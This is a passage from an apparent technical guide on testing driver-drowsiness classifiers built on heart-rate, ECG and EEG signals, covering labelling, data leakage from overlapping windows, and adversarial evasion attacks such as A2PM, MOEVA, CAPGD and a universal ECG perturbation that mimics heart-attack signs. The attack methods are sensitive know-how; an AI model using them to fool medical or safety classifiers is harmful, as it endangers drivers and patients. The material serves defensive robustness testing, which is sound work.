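This rule compares people with themselves, so it doesn't label someone drowsy just for being naturally slow, but it depends heavily on the baseline. For example, if an invented participant has 80 rested reactions with a mean of 300 ms and a standard deviation of 40 ms, the threshold is 420 ms. If one of those reactions had taken 1,500 ms because the participant looked away, the threshold would rise to about 730 ms, and a clearly impaired later session might be labeled awake. A tester should therefore use the median and a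 measure of spread that ignores outliers, or at least check how many labels change when the slowest baseline reactions are removed. The rule also can't label participants 7 and 9, who have no baseline. Leaving them out reduces DROZY to 32 sessions.

Objective labels and self-ratings can give quite different rates of drowsiness. Wang, Ayas and colleagues, in *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors*, analysed four data sets and found that the odds of a "drowsy" label were about 12 times as high with objective labels as with self-ratings (95% confidence interval 3 to 45). But each data set used only one kind of label and one cause of drowsiness, and one of the two "objective" sets labelled people before and after physical exercise. The ratio therefore mixes the effect of the label with the effect of the cause.

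A label should also be independent of the features. If a researcher used HRV to decide which windows were drowsy, a classifier based on HRV would partly be predicting its own input. Vaussenat, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Early Drowsiness Detection via Second-Order Derivative Analysis of Heart Rate Variability*, avoided this by labelling the 60 seconds before each simulator crash as positive and everything else as negative. Their HRV features reached an AUC of 0.863, meaning a random pre-crash sample received a higher score than a random normal one 86% of the time. Steering and lane measures reached 0.999, which is unsurprising because a crash is itself a driving failure. The 25 participants crashed 1,591 times in 49 sessions, about once every three minutes, so many of these crashes may have had little to do with sleepiness.

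### The cost of one label per session

Drowsiness comes and goes within ten minutes, so a single label for a whole session hides this variation. For their eye-movement classifier, Massoz and colleagues labelled each stimulus separately, according to whether the mean reaction time over the following minute reached 500 ms. Only 448 of 3,064 examples (about 15%) reached that threshold.

Suppose a participant is alert for the first four minutes of a session and drowsy for the other six. With 120-second windows that start every minute, three of the nine windows lie entirely in the alert part but still carry the label "drowsy". A perfect detector would therefore appear to miss a third of the windows labelled "drowsy". In the robustness test, an attack that changes the output for one of those three windows from "drowsy" to "awake" would count as a success even though it made the output correct.

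With session labels, a classifier can also predict a window's label by identifying the session it came from, without using any information about drowsiness. For example, a person's typical heart rate may be enough to identify the session.

Labelling each event separately avoids this. In *Improving Generalization of Drowsiness State Classification by Domain-Specific Normalization* (2023), eleven people drove a simulated empty road for 90 minutes and corrected random drifts out of the lane. The study labelled each drift by the driver's reaction time, which gave 1,221 drowsy and 1,731 alert samples, with both classes in every session. *Calibration-Free EEG-based Driver Drowsiness Detection with Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses the same kind of recordings and takes only the three seconds of EEG before each drift. It excludes sessions with fewer than 50 samples of either class, which removes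 people who rarely became drowsy.

Heart-rate features need longer windows, but DROZY would still allow finer labels. A 120-second window contains roughly 15 to 20 reactions, enough to label the window by its median reaction time. The tester would have to decide before training whether to keep borderline windows.

### How overlapping windows leak

A session of $S$ seconds, cut into windows of $W$ seconds that each overlap the previous one by half, gives

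$$n=\frac{2S}{W}-1$$

windows, rounded down. For DROZY's 600-second sessions and 120-second windows, $n$ is 9. The 42 planned sessions would give 378 windows, and the 36 complete ones give at most 324.

Now suppose a tester puts a random 30% of the windows in the test set, as Vitorino and colleagues did. Each of the seven inner windows in a session shares half its signal with the window before it and half with the window after it. The chance that at least one of these neighbours is in the training set is $1-0.3^2=0.91$. The first and last windows have one neighbour each, so their chance is 0.7. The average is

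$$\frac{7\times0.91+2\times0.7}{9}=0.86.$$

About 86% of the test windows therefore share half their signal with at least one training window. For 38%, both neighbouring windows are in the training set, so the model has already trained on every heartbeat in the test window. Other window lengths give similar results.

| Window length | Windows per session | Windows in 36 sessions | Test windows that share half their signal with a training window | Test windows whose whole signal is in the training set |
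|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 19 | 684 | 89% | 44% |
| 120 s | 9 | 324 | 86% | 38% |
| 150 s | 7 | 252 | 85% | 35% |
| 210 s | 4 | 144 | 81% | 25% |

Two windows that share half their signal usually have similar features. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a nearest-neighbours classifier can label the test window by finding the training window that overlaps it. The two windows always have the same label if labels apply to whole sessions.

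### The same person on both sides

A random split is still unsafe after the overlap is removed. With five separate 120-second windows per session, the chance that a test window has no other window from its session in the training set is $0.3^4$, or less than 1%. For nearly every test window, the model has therefore trained on data from the same person and session, with the same label.

People differ more from each other than they change with sleep loss, as the SDNN figures from Duverger and colleagues showed. A model can use these differences to recognise individuals, which helps it only with people in its training data.

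The remedy is to keep whole groups of windows together. Which group to use depends on the claim that the test should support.

| What stays together | What a good score supports | What can still inflate the score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random windows) | Filling gaps in recordings the model has already seen | Shared signal, session and person |
| Blocks of time, with a gap between them | Later minutes of a known session | Session and person, and the label if it covers the whole session |
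| Whole sessions | A known driver on another occasion | The person's usual values |
| Whole people | A new driver in the same experiment | Anything the experimenters changed along with sleep loss |
| Whole data sets | New drivers, sensors and causes of drowsiness | Tuning the model on the new data set |

When windows overlap by half, leaving out one window between the blocks is a sufficient gap. A split by session suits a system that each driver calibrates before use, but a car that must work for any driver needs at least a split by person. In DROZY, even a split by person does not remove the effects of darkness, coffee and time of day, because they affected all participants in the same way. A tester can reduce this problem by scoring the second and third sessions separately, since the lights were off in both.

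### How far scores fall with new drivers

The closest evidence comes from *Impact of Missing Inter-Beat Intervals on Heart Rate Variability Features*, by Styanidis, Lourenço and colleagues. Like the DROZY attack study, they used HRV features from half-overlapping windows, but theirs were always 120 seconds long. Twenty people each drove a simulator for about an hour on four occasions, two by day and two at night, and rated their own sleepiness. The researchers trained each model on a random 80% of the windows and tested it on the rest, ten times. They then trained on 19 people and tested on the twentieth, for each person in turn.

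| Model | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, new person | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 71.2% | 55.6% | 15.6 points |
| Random forest | 78.8% | 56.3% | 22.5 points |
| Gradient boosting | 75.8% | 54.9% | 20.9 points |

A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each trained on a different sample of the data. It had the best score under the random split, but its score also fell the most on new people. The abstract reports a fall of approximately 15%, which matches only the support vector machine's result. Results for new people varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 18 points. The experiment doesn't show how much of the fall came from overlap and how much from familiarity, because it changed both together.

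The same study shows how a weak baseline can distort a robustness result. Styanidis and colleagues deleted 30% of the heartbeats at random to imitate a poor sensor. This lowered the random forest's accuracy by 4.5 points under the random split. On new people, accuracy fell by only 2.4 points, and it rose by about a point when the missing beats came in blocks. Accuracy on new people was already close to chance and had little room to fall, so the smaller drop does not mean the model was more robust.

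*DrowsyDG-Phys*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, goes further by testing models on data sets they were not trained on. Its benchmark combines four simulator experiments with 27 to 63 participants each. The drowsiness came from cabin heat and carbon dioxide, lack of sleep, mental work or monotony. The models received heart, breathing and skin-conductance signals. In one test, the models were trained on 60% of the people in a data set and classified the other 40%. In the other, they were trained on three data sets and classified the fourth. The table gives the mean accuracy over the four data sets.

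| Model | New people, same data set | New data set |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 76% | 51% |
| Support vector machine | 60% | 53% |
| Random forest | 75% | 41% |
| LightGBM | 66% | 52% |
| DrowsyDG-Phys (neural network) | 88% | 79% |

The support vector machine labelled every window awake in two of the new data sets and every window drowsy in the other two. It still reached 75.6% accuracy in the monotony experiment, because 75.6% of the windows were drowsy. An attacker would have no drowsy predictions to flip to awake in the first two data sets, and small perturbations might well have no effect in the other two.

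The neural network's reported ten-point fall is probably an underestimate, because Wang and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on the target data set was highest. A carmaker could not do this for new drivers. Some of the figures also conflict. Accuracy is a weighted average of the shares of drowsy and awake windows that a model classifies correctly, so it can't be higher than both. But in the mental-work experiment, the network's accuracy is 76.3% and the two shares are 62.4% and 73.7%. Unless the researchers averaged these measures in different ways, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

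Results from the 2026 sleep-deprivation pilot by Duverger and colleagues look much better, with mean accuracies of 86 to 91% on new people, but accuracy varied widely between participants. All four models were at least 99% accurate for one participant but only 53 to 80% accurate for another. The support vector machine detected only 8% of one person's tired windows. The averages are also somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the time-domain features based on their results in the same cross-validation, where they performed best.

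The scaling is a bigger problem for use in a car. Duverger and colleagues standardised each feature separately for each person, apparently over the rested and tired drives together. Suppose one person's SDNN rises from 40 to 54 ms and another's from 110 to 124 ms. After this scaling, both people's values rise from −1 to +1, and a single threshold at zero separates the two states. With a new driver, a car has no tired drive to include in the calculation. It could standardise against an earlier rested drive, but that different method would need its own test.

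There is less evidence from real roads. The study of 86 drivers in real traffic, described earlier, reached 61% across three levels of sleepiness. Vitorino and colleagues also cite the Sleep-EYE project, in which people drove on a Swedish highway and models detected the drowsy class with over 65% accuracy. Those models used eye movements as well as HRV, so accuracy with HRV alone could be lower. Neither figure measures how much performance drops from simulator to road, because that would require testing the same trained model in both.

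Physiological differences between settings are a reason to expect poor transfer. In the four-data-set analysis of drowsiness labels described above, drowsiness went with a higher heart rate during monotonous driving, but apparently with a lower one among sleep-deprived drivers. The printed coefficient for the sleep-deprived drivers is positive, but its confidence interval is entirely negative, so a minus sign is probably missing. A model that learned one of these patterns would make systematic errors on data that followed the other.

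### Checks before the first attack

1. **Count the recordings.** List the complete sessions, the windows in each and the labels per person. For DROZY with 120-second windows, a total above 324 means that something is wrong.
2. **Split before cutting.** Assign people to the training or test set first, then cut the windows. Have the program stop if a person appears in both.
3. **Keep the test people out of every choice.** Set the scaling, features, model settings and alarm threshold on the training people alone, and keep people together in the tuning folds too. If the system needs a personal baseline, use only data that a new driver could supply.
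4. **Shuffle the session labels.** Give whole sessions random labels, retrain the model and repeat this several times. The labels now contain no information about drowsiness, so the average score should fall to chance. If it stays well above chance, the model is recognising people or sessions.
5. **Compare with trivial models.** The classifier should clearly beat one that always says "awake", one that always says "drowsy" and one that uses only mean heart rate.
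6. **Look at each person.** Report the recall on drowsy windows and the false-alarm rate for every test person, with the number of windows behind each, since a handful of windows gives a very uncertain figure.
7. **Freeze the model.** Save the trained model, the threshold and the list of test windows, so that the clean and attacked scores refer to exactly the same system.

If the model fails the shuffling test, the tester should fix the data split before going on. If it passes but barely beats the trivial models on new people, the tester can still use an attack to measure how easily its outputs change, but the model had little ability to detect drowsiness in the first place.

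## Defining perturbations that a heart, brain or sensor could produce

After freezing the model, the tester has to decide which changes an attack may make. These changes form the set $\Delta$ in the formula for an evasion attack. Image researchers usually limit only the size of the change, because a photograph with slightly altered pixels still shows the same thing. A size limit alone doesn't work for a table of HRV features, because its columns depend on each other.

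### Altering the signal or the features

An attacker can alter the recording or the RR intervals and let the usual software recompute the features. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, call this a problem-space attack. It keeps the features consistent, but somebody has to program suitable alterations for each kind of data, and every attempt takes more computation. Altering the feature table directly is faster, and the same program can attack many kinds of table, but the result may be a row that no recording could produce.

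*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) assumes that changing features directly is a fair substitute for changing the underlying signal, as long as the attack respects the known relations between features. For HRV, this substitute saves little time, because a 120-second window holds about 130 intervals and a computer can recompute most features from them almost instantly. A search program can therefore try thousands of altered series. Altering raw ECG is harder because the beat detector makes yes-or-no decisions, which provide no useful gradient for a gradient attack.

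Perturbing RR intervals can still give a sequence that no heart could produce. Sorting the toy window from the first section into 810, 820, 840, 880 and 900 ms leaves the mean and SDNN unchanged but lowers RMSSD from 48 to 25 ms. A heart could produce five intervals in increasing order, but it could not produce 130 that way because breathing lengthens and shortens the intervals every few seconds.

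### Why a size limit fails on HRV features

As the first section noted, SD1² is half of SDSD², and SD2² is close to 2·SDNN² − SDSD²/2. van Roon, Span and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of Mathematical Relations Between Poincaré Plot Measures*, set out both relations, and dividing the second by the first gives

$$\left(\frac{SD2}{SD1}\right)^2=\frac{4\,SDNN^2}{SDSD^2}-1.$$

SDNN and SDSD therefore determine the other three values. If SDNN is 50 ms and SDSD is 30 ms, then SD1 is 21.2 ms, SD2 is 67.5 ms and SD2/SD1 is 3.18. An attack that lowers only the ratio, from 3.18 to 2.88, changes it by less than 10%, which is within many size limits, but no series of heartbeats has the resulting set of values. For the ratio to reach 2.88 with the same SDNN, SDSD would have to rise to 32.8 ms and SD2 would have to fall to 66.8 ms. High-frequency power and the number of large beat-to-beat changes would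 normally shift too.

This matters for the drowsiness study by Vitorino and colleagues, in which the attacked models used SDSD, SDNN, SD2 and SD2/SD1 as separate inputs. The SD2/SD1 ratio was particularly influential in all six of the study's best models.

The equations are approximate in a short window. According to van Roon and colleagues, they hold for steady series of normal beats that usually last five minutes or more. In the five-beat toy window, the formula gives an SD2 of 35.2 ms, but the true value is 32.5 ms. The error shrinks quickly with more beats. If the last of 133 intervals is 100 ms longer than the first, the mean successive difference is only 0.76 ms, which barely affects SDSD. A tester can measure the remaining error on the clean windows, using the same software, and allow about the same error in adversarial examples.

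Several other relations are easy to check:

- SDSD cannot be more than about twice SDNN.
- Every beat-to-beat change above 50 ms is also above 20 ms, so NN50 cannot exceed NN20.
- Mean heart rate and window length determine the number of beats, which ties NN50 to pNN50. With 133 intervals, 20 large changes give a pNN50 of about 15%.
- LF/HF equals relative low-frequency power divided by relative high-frequency power, and those two shares cannot add up to more than 100%.

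### The Adaptative Perturbation Pattern Method

Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça (2022), in *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns*, developed the Adaptative Perturbation Pattern Method (A2PM) to test systems that detect attacks on computer networks. The later drowsiness study used the same method. A2PM needs the feature list and the model's predicted classes but no gradients, so it also works on boosted trees and nearest neighbours. It proceeds as follows:

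1. For each class separately, the program records the lowest value $m$ and the highest value $M$ of every numerical feature. If data arrive in batches, it can update these limits gradually.
2. It picks features at random. In the network tests, each numerical feature had a 60% chance of changing.
3. For each chosen feature, it draws a random number $\varepsilon$, usually between 0.1 and 0.3, and computes the change $P=(M-m)\times\varepsilon$.
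4. It adds or subtracts $P$ at random. A value already at the minimum always goes up, and one at the maximum always goes down.
5. It caps the result at $m$ or $M$.
6. For categories, a combination pattern replaces several values together with a combination already seen in that class. The user can lock some features, and the program then picks only combinations that fit them.
7. It queries the model and tries again on the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. The drowsiness attack ran for up to 30 rounds.

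The table applies one round to a drowsy window. The ranges and random draws are invented.

| Feature | Range among drowsy windows | Original | $\varepsilon$ and direction | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDNN | 30 to 110 ms | 50 ms | 0.2, down | 16 ms | 34 ms |
| SDSD | 15 to 75 ms | 30 ms | 0.1, up | 6 ms | 36 ms |
| SD2/SD1 | 1.2 to 4.2 | 3.18 | 0.3, down | 0.90 | 2.28 |

All three new values lie inside the ranges, so A2PM accepts them. But an SDNN of 34 ms and an SDSD of 36 ms require a ratio of 1.60, not 2.28. The changes aren't small either. SDNN falls by 16 ms, more than its average rise of 14 ms during the 30-hour sleep-loss protocol of Duverger and colleagues.

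Changing the feature values of a drowsy window does not change the driver's state, so the label "drowsy" is still correct. However, if the new values look like those of a typical awake window, any classifier that uses only these features will probably classify the driver as awake. The error is then weak evidence of a flaw specific to one model.

A single faulty window can also make the attack stronger. If one drowsy window in the data has an SDSD of 115 ms because the detector missed a beat, the range grows from 60 to 100 ms, so every change to SDSD grows by two-thirds for the same $\varepsilon$. Pooling data from several people to set the ranges causes a similar problem, because one person's window can move towards values that only another person's heart produces. A tester can reduce both problems by cleaning the data first and recording a separate range for each person.

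In A2PM, "realistic" means that values stay within the ranges and combinations observed for their class. Its interval step is meant for uncorrelated numerical features, but HRV features are strongly correlated. The combination step could keep related values together, but HRV values rarely repeat exactly, so locking one feature would often leave no alternative to the original row. Vitorino and colleagues write that their drowsiness attack took correlations into account, but they don't specify which features each step changed. The attack sharply lowered most of the models' scores, so it would be useful to know how many of its examples satisfy the HRV equations.

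The original A2PM paper contains an example with the same kind of inconsistency. A2PM altered the record of an attack that keeps connections to a web server open. The original connection lasted 109 seconds at 0.0825 packets a second, which makes nine packets. Its average gap of 13.6 seconds is consistent with this, since eight such gaps add up to 109 seconds. The altered connection lasts 119 seconds at 0.0429 packets a second, or about five packets, so the average gap should be nearly 30 seconds, but the table lists 19.4 seconds. Vitorino and colleagues still describe the altered record as valid traffic. A2PM did avoid cruder errors made by two image-based attacks, one of which assigned a single connection to two destination ports.

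### Building the constraints into the attack

The 2021 framework by Simonetto and colleagues asks the user to write down the relations between features and turns each into a penalty, which is zero when a row satisfies the relation. For $a=b$ the penalty is $|a-b|$, and for $a\le b$ it is $\max(0,a-b)$. The equation for SD2/SD1 becomes

$$\text{penalty}=\left|\left(\frac{SD2}{SD1}\right)^2-\left(\frac{4\,SDNN^2}{SDSD^2}-1\right)\right|.$$

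The altered row in the A2PM example has a penalty of 2.63. If the model uses features scaled to between 0 and 1, the program has to convert them back to milliseconds before checking the equation.

Two attacks in the framework use these penalties. C-PGD builds on projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and keeps the total change within a limit. C-PGD subtracts the penalties from the quantity it tries to maximise:

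$$\max_{\delta}\; \ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)-\sum_i \text{penalty}_i(x+\delta),$$

where $\ell$ measures how wrong the model's output is for the true class $y$. MoEvA2, which later papers call MOEVA, is a genetic search. It starts with many copies of the original row, which already satisfies every relation, then mutates and recombines them. It keeps the rows that do best on three goals: a wrong classification, a small change and zero penalty. It needs the model's scores but not its gradients.

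Ordinary PGD fooled a neural network on 22% of rejected loan applications and on all the botnet traffic, but none of its examples satisfied the constraints. C-PGD produced valid adversarial examples for 9.85% of the loan applications and none of the botnet traffic. MoEvA2 did so for 97.5% of the applications and all the traffic. Testing with an unconstrained attack can therefore make the risk look greater than it is, and discarding the invalid examples can make a vulnerable model look safe.

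*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) improves the gradient attack with CAPGD, which takes smaller steps when progress stalls, carries some of each step's direction into the next, and also tries a random starting point. After each step, CAPGD recalculates dependent features so that the equations linking them to other features still hold. For HRV, a tester could let the attack change SDNN and SDSD, then recalculate SD1, SD2 and their ratio. The combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and uses the slower MOEVA only where CAPGD fails.

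The table shows some of their results for neural networks designed for tabular data. The accuracy columns cover only the class the attacker wants to disguise, and an invalid example counts as a failed attack.

| Data and network | Accuracy before attack | After CAPGD | After MOEVA | After CAA | Time, MOEVA | Time, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing links, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 8.9% | 75 s | 17 s |
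| Loan applications, RLN | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 50 s | 10 s |
| Intensive-care patients, TabNet | 79.7% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% | 77 s | 25 s |
| Botnet traffic, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 107 s | 116 s |
| Botnet traffic, RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 98 s | 112 s |

The last row makes RLN look robust only because the genetic search stopped too early. With 1,000 rounds of search, the accuracy of both RLN and VIME on botnet traffic fell to zero. A tester should keep increasing the number of rounds until accuracy stops falling.

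None of these data sets contains heartbeats, so the percentages don't apply to drowsiness models, but the methods could work on HRV tables. CAPGD would suit neural networks and support vector machines with smooth kernels. Boosted trees need a search such as MOEVA. A nearest-neighbours model is harder to test with these methods, because a vote among five neighbours gives only six possible scores, and the score often doesn't show whether a change helped.

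### Discounting implausible examples afterwards

AURORA, an open-source program presented by Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, runs several attacks, including A2PM, and then reduces the weight of implausible results. It measures how far an attack moves the data and compares the distance with a threshold:

$$T=2C+\sum_j\left|\mathrm{median}(X_j)\right|,$$

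where $C$ is the number of categorical features and the sum runs over the numerical ones. Distances up to $T$ count in full. If the distance exceeds $T$ by an amount $x$, AURORA multiplies the attack's success rate by

$$w=\begin{cases}1-0.9\,x/T, & 0<x\le T\\[2pt] \dfrac{T}{20x-10T}, & x>T.\end{cases}$$

Past the threshold, AURORA also adds a fixed amount to the distance for each broken category, such as a connection in two states at once.

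In a network-intrusion test, the unconstrained HopSkipJump attack changed 81.8% of the model's predictions, partly by putting values as high as 247,739 into columns that should contain only 0 or 1. The altered inputs had a distance of 147, well above AURORA's threshold of about 4, so AURORA cut the rate to 0.12%. A version of the attack that kept the categories valid changed 42.9% of predictions, and AURORA did not reduce that rate.

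AURORA's discount works poorly on HRV tables. With no categories, the threshold is the sum of the medians. If a tester scales 18 features to between 0 and 1 and their medians average 0.4, the threshold is 7.2. But two rows in such a table are at most $\sqrt{18}$, or about 4.2, apart, so AURORA would not discount anything. If the tester instead centres each feature on zero, the medians are close to zero and AURORA would discount nearly everything. It does not check in either case whether SD2/SD1 agrees with SDNN and SDSD. Silva and colleagues leave dependencies between features to future work.

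Discounting also cannot replace a search for valid examples. In the same test, the model's worst-case robustness score was 73 out of 100 ("robust" on AURORA's scale) against the unconstrained attacks, but 13 ("not robust") against attacks that respected the categories.

### Smooth changes to an ECG

On raw ECG, plain PGD moves each voltage sample up or down by a fixed step, which leaves square-edged jumps that a heart does not produce. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) avoided this in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* by averaging each point of the perturbation with its neighbours. They used five bell-shaped sets of weights, from 5 to 19 samples wide, and optimised the perturbation with the smoothing in place. Smoothing a finished perturbation might have removed the details that fooled the network. This attack had the 74% success rate mentioned in the first section.

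Two clinicians then tried to identify the altered ECG in pairs of original and altered recordings. They succeeded 95% of the time with plain PGD but only 62% with the smooth attack; guessing would give 50%. After Han and colleagues added random noise to the smooth examples and smoothed them again, they could still obtain adversarial examples for 87.6% of the recordings they had successfully attacked.

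Jia and Liao (2025), in *SCAR*, looked for a single waveform that would fool a network when added to any recording, which an attacker could therefore prepare in advance. They limited it to 0.1 or 0.2 mV depending on the electrode, kept its frequencies below 15 Hz and smoothed it over 50 ms. It fooled the network they designed it on for 82% of recordings. It fooled a second type of network 58% of the time, compared with 17% for a perturbation that they filtered only after computing it. It fooled a third type 31% of the time, slightly less than the filtered version's 35%.

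SCAR also shows that a perturbed ECG can remain plausible while its medical meaning changes. In 90% of its successful attacks, the network classified the ECG as showing a heart attack, because the perturbation raised the segment after the main spike, imitating a typical sign of one. Jia and Liao intend SCAR to mislead cardiologists as well. A tester who wants the ECG to keep its original medical meaning would have to reject such an example, even though a heart could produce it.

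These attacks may have little effect on a drowsiness classifier that uses HRV. *ECGadv* (2019), another study of smooth perturbations, reports that three cardiologists gave every altered ECG the same diagnosis as the original. It suggests that they relied on the intervals between peaks, while most of the changes were in the valleys. HRV software also uses only the intervals between peaks. If an R wave is 1 mV high and shaped like a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 ms, adding a 15 Hz wave of 0.2 mV, the most SCAR allows, moves its peak by about 2 ms at most. To change HRV features much more than that, an attacker would probably have to hide beats or create false ones, but a network that reads the raw ECG doesn't have this protection.

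### What faulty sensors and drivers can do

A missed beat is an ordinary fault, but its effect can be larger than that of many attacks. Suppose a 120-second window has 133 intervals of about 900 ms, with an RMSSD of 30 ms and an SDNN of 50 ms. If the detector misses one beat, two intervals merge into one of 1,800 ms. Two of the 131 successive differences are now about 900 ms, so

$$RMSSD\approx\sqrt{\frac{129\times30^2+2\times900^2}{131}}\approx115\text{ ms}.$$

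SDNN rises to about 93 ms, and SD2/SD1 falls from 3.18 to 1.26. Mean heart rate drops by only half a beat per minute, and NN50 changes by two at most. These values satisfy the HRV equations because they come from a single series. A strict limit on perturbation size would exclude this fault but allow the impossible ratio of 2.88.

Cleaning software should remove an interval of 1,800 ms, which exceeds the 1,500 ms upper limit that Duverger and colleagues used. At a faster heart rate, deleting a beat between two 700 ms intervals would merge them into one of 1,400 ms. This would fall below that limit, though their second rule, based on standard deviations, would normally catch it. A tester should therefore delete beats before the cleaning step and use the same cleaning software as the product.

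An uncorrected missed beat adds beat-to-beat variation, which tends to increase as people relax, so it is more likely to cause a false alarm than to hide drowsiness. Smoothing reduces this variation, so it is more likely to hide drowsiness. If a wristband reported the average of each interval and the next one, SDNN would fall only from 50 to 48 ms, but SDSD would fall from 30 to about 22 ms, assuming intervals two beats apart have a correlation of 0.6. A low sampling rate matters less. At 64 samples a second, rounding each beat to the nearest sample would raise an RMSSD of 30 ms to about 32 ms.

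Drivers can also change the features by breathing differently. van Roon and colleagues derive how strongly a rhythm of frequency $f$ affects beat-to-beat variation:

$$SDSD^2=2\int\left(1-\cos(2\pi f\,\overline{RR})\right)S(f)\,df,$$

with the mean interval in seconds. With 900 ms intervals, a breathing rhythm that varies them with a standard deviation of 20 ms produces an SDSD of 26 ms at 15 breaths a minute. At six breaths a minute, a rhythm of the same strength produces only 11 ms. It also moves from the high-frequency band to the low-frequency band, so LF/HF rises sharply. Slow breathing usually strengthens the rhythm, however, which works against the fall in SDSD. A tester can't predict the net effect for a given driver and would need recordings of people who breathe this way.

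EEG amplifiers often measure each electrode against a shared reference electrode, so a disturbance at the reference appears in every channel. An attack that changes only one channel would need a fault at that electrode or access to the data. Drivers can raise their alpha power by closing their eyes, but they can't choose its exact value at each electrode.

### Checking each type of perturbation

An app that rewrites RR intervals as they arrive must also keep their total equal to the elapsed time. If it shortens every 900 ms interval to 850 ms, the 133 intervals of a two-minute window total only 113 seconds, and the app has to add about eight false beats to fill the window. The table includes this check.

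| Perturbation | Who or what could cause it | How to check that it is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth wave added to the ECG | Interference, or an attacker close to the electrodes | Feed it through the real electrodes and amplifier, then detect the beats again |
| Missed or extra beats | Movement or a loose sensor | Delete or add beats in real recordings before the cleaning step, at rates measured in cars |
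| Rounded or smoothed intervals | A wristband's sensor or firmware | Compare the wristband with an ECG recorded at the same time |
| Slow or paced breathing | The driver | Record volunteers who breathe this way, both rested and sleepy |
| Disturbance in every EEG channel | A loose reference electrode, or interference | Add it at the reference and recompute all channels |
| Rewritten RR intervals | A phone app or wristband firmware | Check the range of intervals, the breathing rhythm and the total time |
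| Features changed together | An intruder in the software, or a designer testing the worst case | Test the HRV equations, using the error on clean windows as the tolerance |
| Features changed separately within observed ranges, as in A2PM | An intruder in the software, or a designer measuring the model's margin | Report the share of examples that break the HRV equations, and the attack success rate without them |

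## Comparing model families on heart-rate features

The 2023 study by Vitorino and colleagues is the earliest direct test of drowsiness models against an evasion attack, and nobody appears to have repeated it. It compared support vector machines, nearest neighbours, XGBoost and LightGBM on heart-rate features from DROZY. One XGBoost model kept the best score under attack, which could reflect a real strength of boosted trees or the particular attack and data.

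Other work on heart rate variability compares the same algorithms without attacking them. *Exploiting heart rate variability for driver drowsiness detection using wearable sensors* tried six algorithms on real driving data. A random forest had the best F1 score, 89.0%, and a support vector machine reached 87.2%. The paper calls the random forest robust in the sense that the scores fell by only about four points from training data to test data.

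### The 2023 experiment

Vitorino and colleagues computed 31 features per window, trained the four algorithms at window lengths from 60 to 210 seconds, and tested them on a random 30% of the windows. They then trained smaller models on the 18 most influential features, and these scored about as well as the larger ones.

The researchers measured each feature's influence with SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which divides a model's output for one window among the features. In principle, SHAP adds the feature values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each value changes the output. Two features that carry nearly the same information, such as SDSD and SD1, share the credit for it, so each can look less important than that information is. A tester therefore can't determine from a feature's SHAP value how useful that feature would be to an attacker.

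The attack was A2PM, which changes features at random within the range observed for their class. The goal was to change the model's label from "drowsy" to "awake" within 30 rounds, using only the label the model returned after each attempt.

The table lists four of the models. The last two columns are not from the paper. They were calculated by assuming that all 36 complete DROZY sessions were used and by treating macro F1 as if it were an accuracy measured on independent windows.

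| Model | Window | Clean macro F1 | Test windows, at most | Rough 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 120 s | 81.58% | 97 | ±8 points |
| XGBoost | 150 s | 77.28% | 76 | ±9 points |
| XGBoost | 90 s | 77.21% | 130 | ±7 points |
| Nearest neighbours | 180 s | 77.07% | 54 | ±11 points |

After the attack, only XGBoost with 90-second windows still scored above 60%. The support vector machines' scores fell the most, although one of them had the best clean score in the table. The paper shows many of its results only in charts, including clean scores for other combinations of algorithm and window length and individual scores after the attack. Readers can see how the models rank but have to estimate how far many of the scores fell.

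With a macro F1 of 60%, the most robust model in the study could have missed about half of the drowsy windows. In a hypothetical test set of 100 drowsy and 100 awake windows, a model that classifies 77 of each correctly has a macro F1 of 77%. If an attacker changes only the drowsy windows and the model then detects 45 of them, its macro F1 falls to 60%.

Two of the five authors, Rodrigues and Lourenço, work for CardioID, a company that makes heart sensors for drivers, including one built into a steering wheel. Vitorino and Praça helped create A2PM. Neither interest obviously favours one algorithm over another, and the paper reports that every model was susceptible. But a test by an independent group using a different attack would add more than another test by the same team.

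### What adversarial training changed

Vitorino and colleagues also trained the models on correctly labelled altered windows. After this training, XGBoost with 150-second windows had a macro F1 of 79.19% under attack. The nearest-neighbours model scored 83.33% on clean data and 72.62% on attacked data.

Both results are higher than one would expect from a defence alone. After this training, XGBoost scored higher under attack than the 77.28% it had previously scored on clean data. The nearest-neighbours model gained about six points on clean data, which is three or four windows if the test set had 54. Adding altered copies enlarges a small training set and can shift the class balance, and either effect might raise the scores.

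Another possible explanation is the random split, which leaves most test windows overlapping a training window. If A2PM alters both windows in the same way, the altered training copy may be close to the altered test window and still have the correct label. A nearest-neighbours model could then classify the test window correctly by matching it to that copy. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is correct, splitting the data by person would remove most of the advantage.

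In the preprint's abstract, Vitorino and colleagues said XGBoost benefited especially from adversarial training. In the published version, they say only that the training helped the models preserve significantly higher results. They still call XGBoost the most reliable model and recommend windows of 120 to 150 seconds, even though the one model that stayed above 60% before adversarial training used 90-second windows.

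### How each family might react to the attack

The study did not investigate why the models differed, so the explanations here are conjecture. They depend partly on how far the attack moves a window. Suppose it used the settings of the earlier network tests, in which each feature had a 60% chance of changing by 10 to 30% of its range. With 18 features scaled from 0 to 1, and class ranges nearly that wide, one round moves a window by about

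$$\sqrt{18\times0.6\times0.043}\approx0.68,$$

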